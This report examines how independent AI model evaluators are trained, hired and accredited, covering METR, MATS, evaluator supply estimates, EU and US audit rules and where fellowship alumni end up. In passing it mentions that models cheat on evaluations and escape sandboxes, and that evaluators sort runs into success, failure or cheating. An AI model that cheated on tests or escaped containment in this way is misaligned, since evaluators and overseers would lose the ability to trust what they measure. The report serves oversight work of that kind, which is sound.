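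METR has also red-teamed OpenAI's internal monitoring systems, and its presence at Anthropic has grown. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. Apollo Research has argued for "embedded" evaluators with deep and lasting access. By the access test in the first section, people who learn the job this way have not trained outside a developer, even though no developer has ever employed them.

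Newcomers to a testing organisation may not get to see this work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR. The restrictions protect developers' secrets and probably make developers more willing to share them, but also make it harder for junior staff to learn by watching, because only a few colleagues can see the evidence on the most sensitive projects.

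Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, mentors MATS fellows, who can work with a professional evaluator this way without passing METR's hiring process. She tells prospective fellows on her MATS page that she thinks "it's healthy to read transcripts", which they can do with any public model.

### Where METR's staff came from

METR's staff have included former employees of AI developers and people who seem never to have worked for one. Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist and then at OpenAI before founding METR, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. Tom Cunningham, a senior economist, joined in 2025 directly from OpenAI, where he was a data scientist. Ryan Greenblatt came from the non-profit Redwood Research. METR's *Ryan Bloom* describes a former employee who studied computer engineering at the University of Virginia and then developed tasks at METR.

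These cases are too few to give a proportion. METR's team page lists 27 technical staff but gives only their names and job titles. METR's progress reports mention work at a developer for only one of them, Cunningham. The true number is probably higher, because METR looks for people with frontier research experience and many of them will have gained it at frontier developers.

Developers therefore influenced METR's methods through its founder, but people can do senior work there without having worked for a developer. Kinniment leads the creation of METR's benchmarks, and METR lists no developer in her background. She studied physics and worked at two research organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute, and at the non-profit 1DaySooner.

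## What shows that a graduate is qualified?

No examination or licence for evaluating frontier models seems to be widely accepted. Employers mostly rely on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to demand expertise from evaluators, but have mostly not said how to measure it.

### What employers told MATS

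The most direct evidence on hiring comes from interviews John Teichman conducted in late 2025 for MATS Research, the organisation behind the MATS fellowship. The 23 interviewees were hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funding organisations and government bodies. They gave the most weight to having worked directly with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They said they could not risk hiring mistakes because senior staff had so little time to supervise.

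Some found three-month fellowship projects too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. Yet some also wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many candidates. These views are compatible because a month may be enough to see whether someone works well with a particular team, while independence takes longer to judge. The final paper shows little of a mentor's help, such as choosing the question and rescuing the project in week six. The MATS extension already gives many mentors more time to judge independence.

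The study has several weaknesses. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman did all the interviews and the analysis. The report is a synthesis of impressions. It doesn't count how many people held each view or give separate findings for employers that hire evaluators. MATS also benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are crucial to hiring, and the report ends with an appeal for donations.

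A bigger problem is that the interviews show what employers rely on but not whether it works. Testing that would require comparing the later performance of people hired with and without a trusted reference, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Hiring practice also varies. METR, for example, relies mainly on work tests.

### How much each signal reveals

The table compares the five main signals with the skills an evaluator needs. The comparison is a judgement based on how each signal is produced, since no study appears to have measured how accurately these signals identify qualified evaluators.

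| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Diploma | Grounding in statistics and task design | It may reflect attendance more than skill |
| Paper | Ability to finish a study and make careful claims | Co-authors may have done the hard parts |
| Public code | Agent set-up, elicitation and scoring | An AI model may have written most of it |
| Mentor reference | Judgement, independence and reaction to setbacks | Mentors use different standards and may want to help their fellows |
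| Work trial | Performance on the employer's own tasks | It is short, and suits people who can take time off |

A diploma in evaluation, such as Valencia's, is too new for most employers to know what its holders can do. A paper is more informative, but if it has six authors, an employer cannot tell which of them did what, such as who noticed a broken scorer. The employer would probably learn more by asking the candidate about a result the team discarded than by reading the published results.

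Public code is the best evidence of skill for someone without contacts, because an employer can run it. It is weaker evidence now that AI models write so much code. MATS Research's interviewees said that junior engineers often accept AI output uncritically and produce code that someone has to rewrite. A candidate could strengthen the evidence by also publishing work that needs judgement, such as transcripts with a written reason for classifying each run as a success, a failure or cheating.

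References can describe qualities that take months to observe, but readers need to know the referee's standards to interpret them. One complaint in the interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Interviewees suggested that mentors give every departing fellow a structured evaluation covering research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing), speed, communication and independence. For fellows training as evaluators, it would make sense to also rate how carefully they read transcripts. MATS could then compare the ratings with how well fellows did in their next jobs.

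Combining signals helps only if they are reasonably independent. In an invented example, 10 of 100 applicants could do the job, and a signal picks out 80% of the capable ones and 20% of the others. It selects 8 capable people and 18 others, so 31% of those selected can do the job. A second, independent signal of the same quality would leave about 6.4 capable people and 3.6 others, raising the share to 64%. But a fellow's paper and reference usually come from the same project. If the project succeeded mainly because of the mentor's ideas, both will look good for that reason, and the second will raise the share much less. An employer would do better to pair the reference with a work trial.

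### Do references favour insiders?

Relying on references almost certainly excludes some qualified people. A candidate needs a referee whom the employer already trusts, and the usual way to get one is to win a place on a selective programme. MATS rejects the great majority of its applicants, who miss out on both the training and a reference that would have helped them get in elsewhere. Good researchers in countries with few AI safety organisations are probably at the greatest disadvantage. Independent evaluation has a further problem because some of the most trusted mentors work at frontier developers. An organisation that relies on these mentors' references gives developers' staff some influence over who tests their own companies' models.

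Employers rely on references because diplomas are new, papers do not show who did what, and a bad hire takes up supervision that a small team cannot spare. These reasons only partly justify the practice, because work tests like METR's are a reasonable alternative. An employer could start with anonymous work tests and ask for references only at the end. This would still favour people who had practised on similar tasks, but practising on public models is much easier than getting to know a famous researcher.

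### What the rules ask for

The most specific criteria are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary but gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act.

The chapter has two standards. The first applies to any team that evaluates a model, including the developer's own, and requires the team to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, such as biological weapons. Indications that someone is qualified include a PhD, three years' relevant work, "peer-reviewed and recognised publications" and the others mentioned earlier. In a new field, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge also counts.

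The second standard requires independent external evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk, be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations", have information security protocols, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

Ines, the hypothetical evaluator with a physics degree, a bootcamp and a fellowship, has neither a PhD nor three years' experience. She might meet the first standard if her fellowship project became a recognised, peer-reviewed paper. Even without one, she could presumably join a team whose other members had the expertise, because the requirement applies to the team. She would struggle to meet the second standard alone, since she has little experience of conducting evaluations. This seems sensible, but the developer applies these criteria when it appoints an evaluator, so the company whose model is being tested is the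 first to judge who is qualified to test it. The think tank interface wanted the EU's AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme instead.

American states have gone further towards compulsory audits, but their criteria are vaguer. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the auditors must have appropriate expertise, be free from specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards.

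California passed two laws in September. The first, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, among other things, whether applicants have "personnel with sufficient technical expertise", and must write procedures for suspending designated organisations whose competence comes into doubt. No developer has to hire a designated organisation. BSA, a software industry group, opposed the bill, arguing in part that it lacked adequate safeguards for the organisations' competence. BSA has an interest in limiting regulation, but the bill does leave the agency to decide almost entirely what counts as "sufficient" expertise.

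The second Californian law creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors will pay a fee, provide information about themselves and follow rules on independence, but the legislature's summary mentions no test of skill. Registration will therefore show that an auditor can be traced and must follow rules of conduct, which is useful but is weak evidence of competence. The register also may not cover most evaluators. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls needed to comply with state law. If the register uses the same definition, someone who measures a model's hacking ability for a research report probably won't need to register.

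Other schemes are only proposals. A bill published by the New York State Senate would accredit verifiers only if their staff had expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* (2026) reports that a discussion draft in Congress from June 2026 would require verification organisations to hold a licence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

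### Accrediting people as well as organisations

Brundage and colleagues have one of the more detailed proposals for judging individuals. It concerns auditors, who test models as just one part of examining a company's safety claims and practices. They argue that auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Few people have all four, so they would let a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit.

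The proposed accreditation programme would have tiers. Everyone accredited would need a foundation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could add endorsements in areas such as capability evaluation, alignment, control or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and systems for managing quality. People without accreditation could still work on audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis.

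That last provision matters most for newcomers. If only accredited people could work on audits, and accreditation required audit experience, newcomers could not enter the field. The endorsements are also useful, because a person who writes excellent hacking tasks may know nothing about biology. But some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a scheme that favours established auditors. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries should therefore have a large say in the standards, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for the board of their proposed oversight body.

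They model that body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw credentials. A voluntary standard for evaluations, AEF-1, already exists, but the parts they describe cover matters such as independence, access and disclosure rather than evaluators' skill.

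### Could an examination keep up?

Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards change over years, while AI capabilities change within months. California's agency, for example, has nearly 16 months from the law's signing to write its first criteria. In little more than a year, METR's task suite went from challenging the best models to being too easy to measure them reliably. SB 813 does require regular reviews, and a New York bill would have regulators update their rules when they think changes in the science make it necessary.

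The field is also too broad for one paper to cover. NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice guide that government AI institutes published in July, covers only automated evaluations and treats them as a subset of a rapidly evolving field.

Some knowledge stays useful as models change, such as how to keep a set of test items untouched, calculate a confidence interval and investigate a surprisingly good score. But elicitation techniques and the ways models cheat and escape sandboxes change with new models. A written examination on current techniques would soon be out of date, and candidates could pass by memorising them.

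A better test would be a practical examination in which candidates receive the tasks, scorer and transcripts of an evaluation and have to find the faults planted in them. Examiners would replace the material every few months, using faults from recent real tests. Candidates could use AI assistants, as they would at work. To make sure the examination measures the candidate's skill and not the model's, examiners would first remove any fault that a current model finds unaided.

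It would also have to be long. If a candidate finds each fault with probability $q$, and the pass mark is $c$ out of $n$ faults, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

If a strong candidate finds 70% of faults on average, a weak one finds 50%, and the pass mark is 60%, then on a test with 10 faults the weak candidate passes 38% of the time and the strong one fails 15% of the time. With 40 faults, these figures fall to 13% and 6%. Both calculations assume that all the faults are equally hard and that finding one does not help with the next. Forty realistic faults would probably require several separate evaluations and take a few days, about as long as a work trial, but many employers could use the same result, and a candidate without a well-known mentor could earn it.

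Such an examination could test task design, statistics and transcript reading. It could hardly test whether someone can run a project for six months or stand up to a developer who wants a finding removed, so employers would still want references. The examination could support a voluntary certificate now, but a compulsory licence for every evaluator would be premature because nobody has yet shown that any examination predicts good work. Basic rules on containment, confidentiality and conflicts of interest are better suited to licensing, since they change more slowly and breaking them can harm other people.

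Brundage and colleagues also suggest checking finished work by giving a second auditor the same access and asking them to repeat the audit. If the two reach different conclusions, the oversight body can find out why. This check stays up to date because it uses current models and methods. But Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even a basic audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, so an oversight body could afford to repeat only a sample of audits, or parts of each.

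## How many independent evaluators do these routes produce?

Bootcamps, the Valencia programme and full-time fellowships together probably produce about 25 new independent evaluators a year. The number could be as low as 7 or as high as 90, mainly because nobody seems to publish the share of trainees who take evaluation jobs outside frontier developers. The estimate excludes people whom UK AISI, METR and similar employers hire without any of this training.

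The estimate comes from this formula:

$$E = \frac{j}{1+d}\sum_i n_i s_i$$

Programme $i$ offers $n_i$ places a year, and a share $s_i$ of them concern evaluation. A share $d$ of people do a second programme, and a share $j$ end up in an independent evaluation job.

### Places per year

MATS is the largest programme. Its *Summer 2026* page gives a cohort size of 120, and Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, wanted the winter 2026 cohort to be the same size. MATS then added its first autumn cohort, which lasted ten weeks, but does not seem to have published how many fellows it had. Three cohorts of 120 would mean 360 places a year.

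Alumni counts provide a rough check. Kidd gave the total as 446 when MATS was raising money for 2026, and MATS gave it as 631 in August 2026. The increase of 185 in perhaps nine months is equivalent to about 250 a year, close to the 240 that two cohorts of 120 would produce. The low case therefore uses 240 places, the middle case adds a half-sized autumn cohort for a total of 300, and the high case uses the full 360.

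ARENA ran three times in 2026. The first two rounds had 29 and 26 finishers, and ARENA expected to accept around 30 people for the third, so the total is about 85. Valencia had 40 places.

Cohort sizes are harder to find for LASR Labs, Pivotal, ERA and Astra. LASR Labs puts its participants in teams of three or four. Pivotal's summer 2026 mentors included UK AISI researchers, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026), so at least some of its fellows could learn from evaluators. The middle case uses a guess of 100 places a year across the four programmes.

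The total excludes SPAR and the university courses. They teach a lot of people, but most of those people probably still need a full-time programme or a junior job before they can work as evaluators.

### The share that concerns evaluation

In winter 2023–24, 18% of MATS fellows worked on evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, compared with 44% on interpretability. Those figures are too old to use now, and MATS does not seem to publish current ones, but its admissions data for summer 2026 offer a substitute. Mentors across all streams ranked 189 applicants they wanted, and mentors in the dangerous-capability evaluation streams ranked 60 of these, or about 32%.

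This share may be too high, because some of the 60 may have gone to other streams that also ranked them. If half did, the share would be 16%. It may also be too low, because fellows can work on propensity evaluations in streams with other labels, such as AI control. The estimate uses 25% as its middle case, with a range of 16% to 40%, and applies the same shares to the four smaller fellowships.

Everyone at ARENA spends a week on evaluation, but few seem to specialise in it. Across the first two rounds of 2026, 5 of 55 finishers named evaluations as their favourite part of the course. This is a poor guide to their later careers, but there is no better figure, so the middle case assumes that 10% specialise in evaluation. For Valencia, it assumes 100%.

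### People who do two programmes

Adding up program places counts some people more than once. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine fellowships, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The data are from 2025, include policy fellowships, and cover only about half of MATS's alumni at the time.

If each of the 139 did exactly two fellowships, the 647 people filled 786 places, so dividing the number of places by 1.215 gives the number of people. The correction also works when someone does ARENA one year and MATS the next, as long as the programmes stay about the same size, because each year's total then includes some people who also appear in another year's total.

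The overlap differs between programmes. About 15% of the MATS fellows in the data had done another fellowship before MATS, and 7% did one afterwards. For ERA, the figures were roughly 10% before and 20% after, so ERA seems to act partly as a feeder for other programmes. ARENA's overlap may be higher than average, since eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships. The range for $d$ is 10% to 30%.

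### The share who take independent evaluation jobs

The closest published figure comes from MATS, which reports that 75% of its alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. MATS doesn't define what counts as such work, and the figure covers every branch of the field, including developers' safety teams.

Suppose that 75% of trained evaluators stay in AI safety, half of those still do evaluation, and half of that group work outside developers. Then the share of trained evaluators who work as independent evaluators is $j = 0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or about 19%. Only the 75% comes from data, so the range for $j$ is wide, with 10% in the low case, 20% (rounded from 19%) in the middle case and 35% in the high case.

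| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS places × evaluation share | 240 × 16% = 38 | 300 × 25% = 75 | 360 × 40% = 144 |
| Valencia | 40 × 100% = 40 | 40 × 100% = 40 | 40 × 100% = 40 |
| ARENA | 85 × 5% = 4 | 85 × 10% = 9 | 85 × 20% = 17 |
| Four other fellowships | 50 × 16% = 8 | 100 × 25% = 25 | 200 × 40% = 80 |
| Evaluation places in all | 91 | 149 | 281 |
| People, after removing overlap | 70 | 122 | 255 |
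| Share taking independent evaluation jobs | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| **New independent evaluators a year** | **7** | **24** | **89** |

The low and high cases set every input to its worst or best value. The inputs are unlikely to all be that extreme at once, so the true number is more likely to be between 10 and 60. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

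| Input changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Share taking independent evaluation jobs | 12 | 43 |
| Evaluation share of places | 18 | 36 |
| Number of places | 20 | 31 |
| Overlap between programmes (30% or 10%) | 23 | 27 |

The job share affects the estimate most, and it has the least evidence behind it. Programmes could cheaply collect that evidence by asking alumni a year later whether they evaluate models and for whom. Double counting has little effect on the estimate.

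Valencia makes up over a quarter of the evaluation places in the middle case, and that share may be too high. In their announcement, *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, the organisers aimed the course partly at researchers who already worked in AI safety teams, and Mason-Williams took it during his doctorate. If no Valencia graduate changed jobs because of the course, the middle estimate would fall from 24 to 18.

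All these numbers are gross output. Some of the 24 would have become evaluators anyway, so the counterfactual effect of the programmes is smaller.

### How many posts are there?

The two best-documented employers have about 127 technical staff between them: 27 at METR in November 2026 and just over 100 at UK AISI in June. Not all of UK AISI's technical staff evaluate models. Apollo Research, CAISI and most other institutes do not seem to publish comparable figures, so the worldwide total is unknown but probably in the low hundreds.

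UK AISI's technical staff grew by about 33 people a year between February 2024 and June 2026. That is more than the middle estimate for all the programmes combined, and the programmes were smaller then. Unless the high estimate is closer to the truth, UK AISI must have hired many people who had not come through a bootcamp or fellowship. Its job advertisements are consistent with such hiring.

The next few years may be different. If 15% of the 127 leave each year (an assumption), about 19 posts will open annually without any growth. If the two organisations also grow by 25% a year, about 51 will open. UK AISI listed no technical openings in late November, so the lower number may be closer for now. If so, the programmes would produce more independent evaluators than these two employers could hire, and some of the 24 would have to work elsewhere or leave evaluation. $j$ depends on vacancies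 as well as on what trainees want, so doubling the number of trainees would not double the number of evaluators.

Frontier developers do not seem to publish the size of their evaluation teams either. MATS lists five of the 11 Anthropic mentors in its autumn 2026 stream under capability and propensity evaluations, so Anthropic has at least about five evaluators, and almost certainly many more.

### Why more applicants do not mean more evaluators

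Interest in the field is growing much faster than the number of jobs. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (2025) reported that applications to MATS were rising by 70% a year and, citing BlueDot Impact, that applications there were rising 4.7-fold. ARENA's applications rose by 54% between its first two rounds of 2026, while its number of finishers fell slightly.

MATS has kept up better with applications. Going from two cohorts of about 100 to three of 120 would raise its places by 80%, slightly more than the 70% annual growth in applications. But adding a third cohort is a one-time gain. Its summer cohort grew by 22% between 2025 and 2026, and if places grew at that rate while applications kept rising by 70% a year, an applicant's chance of admission would fall by more than a quarter every year.

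Money and office space partly limit how many evaluators these routes produce. Four ARENA 8.0 participants said its shared office was so crowded that they found it hard to concentrate. But the people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 said the main limit is the number of senior people who can supervise others. They said each senior researcher can take only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, and an organisation that grows too fast may overwhelm its senior staff.

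A simple model shows how strict this limit is. If an organisation has $S$ people able to supervise, each can take $k$ juniors at a time, and a junior needs supervision for $L$ years, then it can take on

$$\text{juniors per year} = \frac{kS}{L}$$

A hypothetical testing organisation has 30 technical staff, ten of whom can each supervise two juniors at a time. If juniors need 18 months of supervision before working independently, the organisation can take about 13 a year, whether 200 people apply or 2,000. Losing one supervisor would reduce that by more than one a year until the post is filled. If better training beforehand cut the supervision period to a year, the same ten supervisors could take 20 juniors a year.

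METR says it could raise enough money to become many times larger but cannot find enough people, even though MATS turns away about 19 in 20 applicants. METR is short of people who can lead work and supervise others, and most fellowship applicants cannot do that yet.

Fellowships reach the same limit earlier. At MATS's minimum of an hour a week per fellow, a twelve-week cohort of 120 takes 1,440 hours of mentors' time. Some mentors can take on many fellows over time, as Neel Nanda has in interpretability, where he has worked with about 60 MATS fellows so far. Evaluation would benefit from a few mentors like him, but a programme that relies on one person to train 60 others is fragile.

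Because supervision is scarce, employers are very selective. MATS Research's interviewees said they mostly had to hire people who could work with little guidance and contribute right away. This makes sense for each organisation but slows the field's growth, since the juniors they turn away now would be supervisors in a few years. Some larger organisations, however, had enough supervisors to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

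One possible remedy is to train more supervisors directly. MATS has opened a residency that accepts up to 30 people a year, and Kidd described the plan as a one- to two-year programme for senior researchers. If six of the 30 worked on evaluation and each later supervised two juniors for 18 months at a time, they would add about eight junior places a year, a third of the middle estimate. The six residents and two juniors each are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a few more supervisors could increase the number of evaluators as much as another large cohort of beginners would.

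### AI tools and junior work

AI tools are likely to make it harder to get a first job. The organisations MATS Research interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work, and more people with research taste and the judgement to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations still preferred people who can quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but they expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

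These are employers' forecasts, and when asked about its similar 2024 report, MATS Research said it had not formally checked how accurate its forecasts had been. Still, the direction of the forecasts seems right. Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and juniors used to learn on this kind of work. METR has already moved its task-writing from a bounty open to anyone to a contract for experienced engineers.

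AI tools could also loosen the supervision limit. If a model can explain a failed run or find the bug in a scorer, a junior needs less of a senior colleague's time, which raises $k$ in the formula above. But a junior who accepts AI output uncritically takes up more of that time, and the interviews include complaints about juniors doing this. The habit is particularly serious in evaluators, since their job is to notice when a model's output looks right but is wrong.

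### Who pays, and what a trainee costs

Most of these programmes depend on one funder. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, about $20.0 million (96%) of it from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. MATS has become more dependent on this funder as it has grown. In 2024, Coefficient Giving supplied about 65% of a $6.2 million total.

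Besides paying for Valencia, Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) recommended £817,200 for ARENA in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* page lists £230,010 for LASR. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research* (2024) entry lists £686,000 for Pivotal's fellowships, and Good Ventures also lists £709,496 over two years for ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps.

If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, most of the places in the estimate could disappear within a year or two. Evaluators at UK AISI would keep their jobs, because the government pays them, but the institute would have fewer trained applicants. Relying on one funder also gives its staff a lot of influence over which skills and risks people learn about. More funders would help with both problems, and governments that want independent testing have an obvious reason to fund training too.

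Developers contribute comparatively little. MATS lists an estimated $120,000 in AI subscriptions and coding tools from OpenAI in March 2026, and earlier credits from Google ($100,000) and Anthropic ($35,000). Fellows who use these tools or credits fail a strict version of the funding test.

The cost per trainee is hard to work out because none of these grants is for a stated number of people. ARENA's grant would come to about £15,000 per finisher if it covered two rounds and just under £10,000 if it covered three. Kidd gives the best direct figure, $40,800 for each additional MATS fellow. The stipend has risen since then, so the current cost is probably several thousand dollars higher.

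Kidd's figure is a marginal cost, so it leaves out most of what MATS would spend anyway. It may also exclude the extension. If so, nine extra months at the current stipend for the 75% of fellows who continue would raise the average cost per fellow by about $52,000, to around $93,000. Dividing MATS's 2025 donations by about 200 fellows gives a similar figure, $104,000, though some of that money may have been for 2026.

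The cost per independent evaluator is higher, because most trainees do something else. If one in five fellows in an evaluation stream takes an independent evaluation job, each such evaluator costs about $204,000 at Kidd's marginal rate, or about $460,000 with the extension. This puts no value on the other four, who may do useful work elsewhere. METR's advertised technical salaries start at about $286,000 a year, so training an evaluator costs roughly one or two years' salary at most. Over a career, salary is by far the larger expense, and a funder who pays only for training will mostly be training people for employers who can afford to hire them.

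## Do graduates end up at frontier developers anyway?

Some graduates do join frontier developers, but no programme seems to publish how many. Perhaps 5–10% of fellowship graduates take jobs outside the safety teams at developers, or work elsewhere on making AI more capable. Another group, probably larger, joins the developers' safety teams. Programmes normally count this second group as successes, which is reasonable if the aim is to make AI safer, but its members are not independent evaluators.

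The published figures are hard to interpret because the same job can be counted in different ways. In the table, "capabilities work" means work that makes models more powerful, such as pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

| Job | AI safety work? | Capabilities work? | Independent evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models at METR or UK AISI | Yes | No | Yes |
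| Testing models at Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Pretraining models at Anthropic | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Studying the inside of models at a university | Yes | No | No |

People who worry that safety programmes speed up AI development mostly want to know how many graduates take pretraining jobs. Jobs testing models at Anthropic matter at least as much for the supply of independent evaluators, but the published data don't show how many graduates take them.

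### What "80% work in AI safety" includes

When advertising its ninth programme in 2025, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security. These included "200+" at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research.

The 200 is probably close to the whole 80%, rather than a count of people at leading employers. MATS had trained about 450 people by then. If roughly 200 were in the two 2025 cohorts, about 250 had graduated earlier, and 80% of 250 is 200. The number is therefore almost no help in working out how alumni divide between frontier developers and other employers.

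MATS again gave a figure of about 80% in its advertisement for summer 2026, and said that around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups. Its more recent figure, for everyone who graduated before 2026, is 75%. If the share among older alumni stayed at 80%, the share among 2025 graduates would have to be about 69% to give that average. The 2025 graduates have had less time to find jobs, and some may still have been in the MATS extension, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the job market has become harder.

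Three other programmes publish placement rates, but none of the rates separates frontier developers from other employers. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and Talos, a policy fellowship, reports 70% (58 of 83). BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term.

### Graduates who leave safety work

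In early and mid-2024, MATS ran the oldest and most detailed of the surveys, asking alumni of its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) what they were doing. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

That 1.4% was originally 7%, and the numbers are so small that excluding four people reduced it fivefold. MATS first listed five people in capabilities work, then removed two who had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered. It excluded two more because they first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including these two late respondents would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considered this misleading because other alumni had also answered late and were not in the total.

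MATS published how these three described their jobs. Two worked at Anthropic, a frontier developer, one on the pretraining team and the other on "alignment and pretraining", which is partly safety work. The third worked at a business incubator on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which most people wouldn't call capabilities work.

The survey cannot show how many others worked for developers. Kidd explains in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that people on developers' safety teams generally chose "alignment/control", and some also chose "capabilities". The 49% would therefore include evaluators at both Anthropic and METR. Kidd added that MATS was looking up where each alumnus worked, usually from public information, and would publish the results separately. MATS does not seem to have published a full breakdown by employer, though it was working on a new impact analysis in 2026.

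A broader estimate comes from the previous section's 2025 data on 647 current and former fellows of nine fellowships. Excluding those explicitly on safety teams, about 30 of them (4.5%) worked at frontier developers. Some of these may have had jobs such as policy or operations, which do not make models more powerful. The researcher who compiled the data extracted it partly with AI tools, judged by eye who worked in AI safety, and described the results as a rough guide.

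The figure is probably too low for technical fellowships. Only 218 of the 647 people attended MATS, while well over 200 attended policy or journalism fellowships, whose graduates have less reason to join a developer's engineering staff. If all 30 people had come from MATS, they would be 14% of its fellows in the data. The true share for MATS is presumably between 4.5% and 14%.

Two more estimates come from the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay that a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving published in March 2026. One reader asked how far such programmes feed people into capabilities work. Another used the 2024 survey to estimate about three people in capabilities for every 100 in safety. A third cited "longitudinal MATS career data" showing eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities, or 12.5 in capabilities for every 100 in safety. This commenter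 referred to "our alumni", so presumably works at MATS and may be Kidd. The underlying data do not seem to be public, and the comment gives no date, sample size or definition of either role.

The ratio is still useful as a rough check. If 75% of alumni work in safety, and eight work in safety for each one in capabilities, then about 9% work in capabilities, which is between the limits of 4.5% and 14%. About 20 of the 30 people at developers outside the safety teams would then have come from MATS. That seems plausible, although a capabilities job may not be at a frontier developer.

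People disagree about whether one in nine is a bad result. The same commenter thought that one new safety researcher could offset perhaps 100 new capabilities researchers, because far fewer people work on safety. By that standard, MATS would be doing well even if most of its alumni went into capabilities. This argument does not apply to independent evaluation, because when an evaluator joins a developer, there is one fewer outside person to check its claims, even if the evaluator does good safety work there.

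### How much the missing answers matter

More than half of MATS's alumni did not answer the 2024 survey. Suppose a share $r$ of alumni respond, and a share $s$ of those who respond work in capabilities. Respondents in capabilities then make up $rs$ of all alumni. The people who did not respond make up $1-r$, and anywhere from none to all of them could work in capabilities. The true share $T$ therefore satisfies

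$$rs \le T \le rs + (1-r)$$

With $r = 0.46$ and $s = 0.014$, the range is 0.6% to 54.6%. The same calculation for the 78% in alignment work gives a range of 36% to 90%.

These limits are extreme, and they don't justify believing that half of MATS's early alumni work in capabilities. But they require no assumptions about who chose to answer, so they are a fair measure of what the survey alone can establish. The gap between the limits is $1-r$, whatever people answer. To narrow it to 10 percentage points without further assumptions, a programme would need to find out what 90% of its alumni are doing.

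A narrower estimate needs an assumption about the people who did not answer. If they were $k$ times as likely as respondents to work in capabilities, the true share would be

$$T = s\,(r + (1-r)k)$$

People who leave the field for a job they expect MATS to disapprove of may well ignore its survey, so $k$ is probably above 1. If non-respondents were five times as likely as respondents to work in capabilities, the share would be about 4%, and if they were ten times as likely, about 8%. To reach the 9% implied by the later ratio, $k$ would have to be about 12, which seems too high for non-response to be the whole explanation. Some alumni probably moved into capabilities after the 2024 survey, and later cohorts may have had different careers.

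Of 17 AI safety talent programmes that publish claims about outcomes, only two give a response rate for the survey behind them. Programmes do not need to rely on surveys to find out where their graduates work. Most people's employers are public information, so staff could look up the alumni who did not reply. They would miss a few people and misclassify others, especially those whose job title is just "member of technical staff", but they could probably identify the employers of well over half of them.

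### A misleading column in the 2025 survey data

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the survey, groups 106 of these people by their latest cohort. The percentages in its "frontier lab" column range from 50% to 100%. Taken at face value, they mean that about 86 of the 106 people across all cohorts, or 81%, are at a frontier developer.

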